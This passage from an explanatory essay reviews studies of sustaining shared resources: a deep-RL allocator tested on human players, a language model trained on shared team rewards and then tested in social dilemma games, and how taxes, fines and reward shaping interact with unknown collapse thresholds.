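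In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) instead trained an artificial agent to allocate a shared pool among four players. The pool started at its maximum of 200 units. In each round, the agent divided some or all of the pool among the players, and each player chose how much of their share to return. Returned units grew by 40%. The game ended early if the pool ran out.

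If the allocator hands out all 200 units of a full pool, players can keep about 57 in total without shrinking it, because the other 143 grow back to 200. But if the allocator always divides the pool equally, each returned unit adds 1.4 units to the pool and brings the player who returned it only 0.35 in the next round, so selfish players will keep everything. An allocator can reward returns by giving more to players who returned more, but under a strictly proportional rule, a player who returns nothing in one round receives nothing in all later rounds.

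The researchers built neural networks that imitated how people had played, then trained the allocator on these simulated players. Its reward was the total that all players kept over the whole game. They tested the allocator and three fixed rules on 640 new participants, with 40 groups under each of the four.

| Allocation rule | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Players still active in those games |
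|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | All four |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | All four |
| Proportional to the last return | 60% | Never all four |
| Trained allocator | 65% | All four in more than half of the games |

*Results from Koster and colleagues' first experiment.*

The trained allocator was only slightly better than the proportional rule at sustaining the pool, but more people were still taking part, and players kept about 150% more in total. It gave more generously when the pool was large. It often excluded players who returned little, but usually let them back in soon. The researchers later turned this policy into a simpler rule that people could understand, which worked equally well.

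This is good evidence that a system trained for the group's benefit can sustain a resource used by people with their own interests. Koster and colleagues did not change the players' preferences, though. The allocator controlled access to the pool, a power nobody has over the fish in an open sea. It could also detect when the pool was shrinking, and it had been trained on simulated games in which an empty pool did no lasting damage.

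### Training a model on the team's result

A shared reward might teach agents a habit of cooperation that carries over to new situations. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a language model in teams of up to nine copies on tasks such as building software. They gave every copy the same credit for the team's result, without estimating what each had contributed. They then tested versions of the model from different points in training on games it had not been trained on.

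In a public goods game, the average contribution rose from about half of a player's money at training step 50 to 81% at step 100. It then fell to 31% at step 150 and recovered to 51% when training ended at step 200. All versions started generously, but from step 150 onwards nobody contributed in the final round of 71% of games. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training.

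The model also became more cautious in a game where eight players chose between a guaranteed reward and a larger one that required at least six of them to cooperate. The share who cooperated fell from 98% to 56%. In their written reasoning, the agents increasingly mentioned the safety of the guaranteed reward and doubted that enough others would join in, but they did not become more openly selfish. This resembles the middle range of the two-state game, where restraint is worthwhile only for an agent that expects it from others.

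In a fishery game, all versions requested between 1.00 and 1.06 times the sustainable quota, and the stock never collapsed. The game gave them the quota, so it tested whether they would keep to a limit, not whether they could find one. Even a small excess can matter over time. In the GovSim lake, a group that always took 1.06 times the current sustainable yield would cut the stock by 6% a month and halve it in about 11 months.

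Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparable model on individual rewards, so their results cannot show that collective rewards caused the changes. The results are still evidence against the idea that rewarding agents for a team's success reliably makes them cooperate in other settings, because the agents' behaviour depended heavily on enforcement when the games had individual payoffs.

### A better motive does not reveal the limit

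Agents given a different reward still have to learn how much use a resource can withstand. If every user cares only about the group's total, the group has the same interests as a sole owner, and a sole owner can overshoot too. The lone learner that Lindkvist and Norberg studied lost much of its efficiency when they added a threshold. *How experience affects sustainable behavior when sharing a common pool resource* (2026) reports that most human participants struggled to learn sustainable use even when their partners were willing to cooperate, partly because they had trouble learning how the resource and the other users behaved.

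A shared reward can still reduce the risk. When Diekert's five farms know only that 20 units are safe and each searches selfishly for the limit, they have a 35% risk of ruining the reservoir. If each farm cared equally about all five, they would search as cautiously as a sole owner, and the risk would fall to 20%, which remains because they still don't know the limit.

A designer can use a tax to make overshoot less likely without knowing the limit itself, but has to know the range of possible limits. In the earlier game with a limit somewhere between 40 and 120 tons, untaxed users take 100 tons, and the resource has a 25% chance of surviving. A tax worth 0.6 tons of fish on every ton they take, payable even after a collapse, makes the group's best total of 60 tons an equilibrium and raises the chance of survival to 75%.

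A cruder penalty can help even if it starts at the wrong total. If a heavy fine applies to any total above 80 tons, the users take 80, and the resource survives half the time. Their expected catch is 40 tons, compared with 45 under the tax and 25 with neither. A fine that starts at 120 tons would have no effect. The designer therefore needs a reasonable idea of where the risk of collapse begins, and a designer who does not suspect a threshold at all might choose a reward that leads users to exceed it.

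A better reward also cannot prevent accidents during learning, because agents that keep exploring at random near a threshold are likely to cross it eventually. A shaping potential that falls well before the suspected limit could steer their deliberate choices away from it while they learn. But if the limit is closer than the designer thought, the agents may destroy the resource before they reach an equilibrium, and the proof that shaping leaves the equilibria unchanged does not rule this out.
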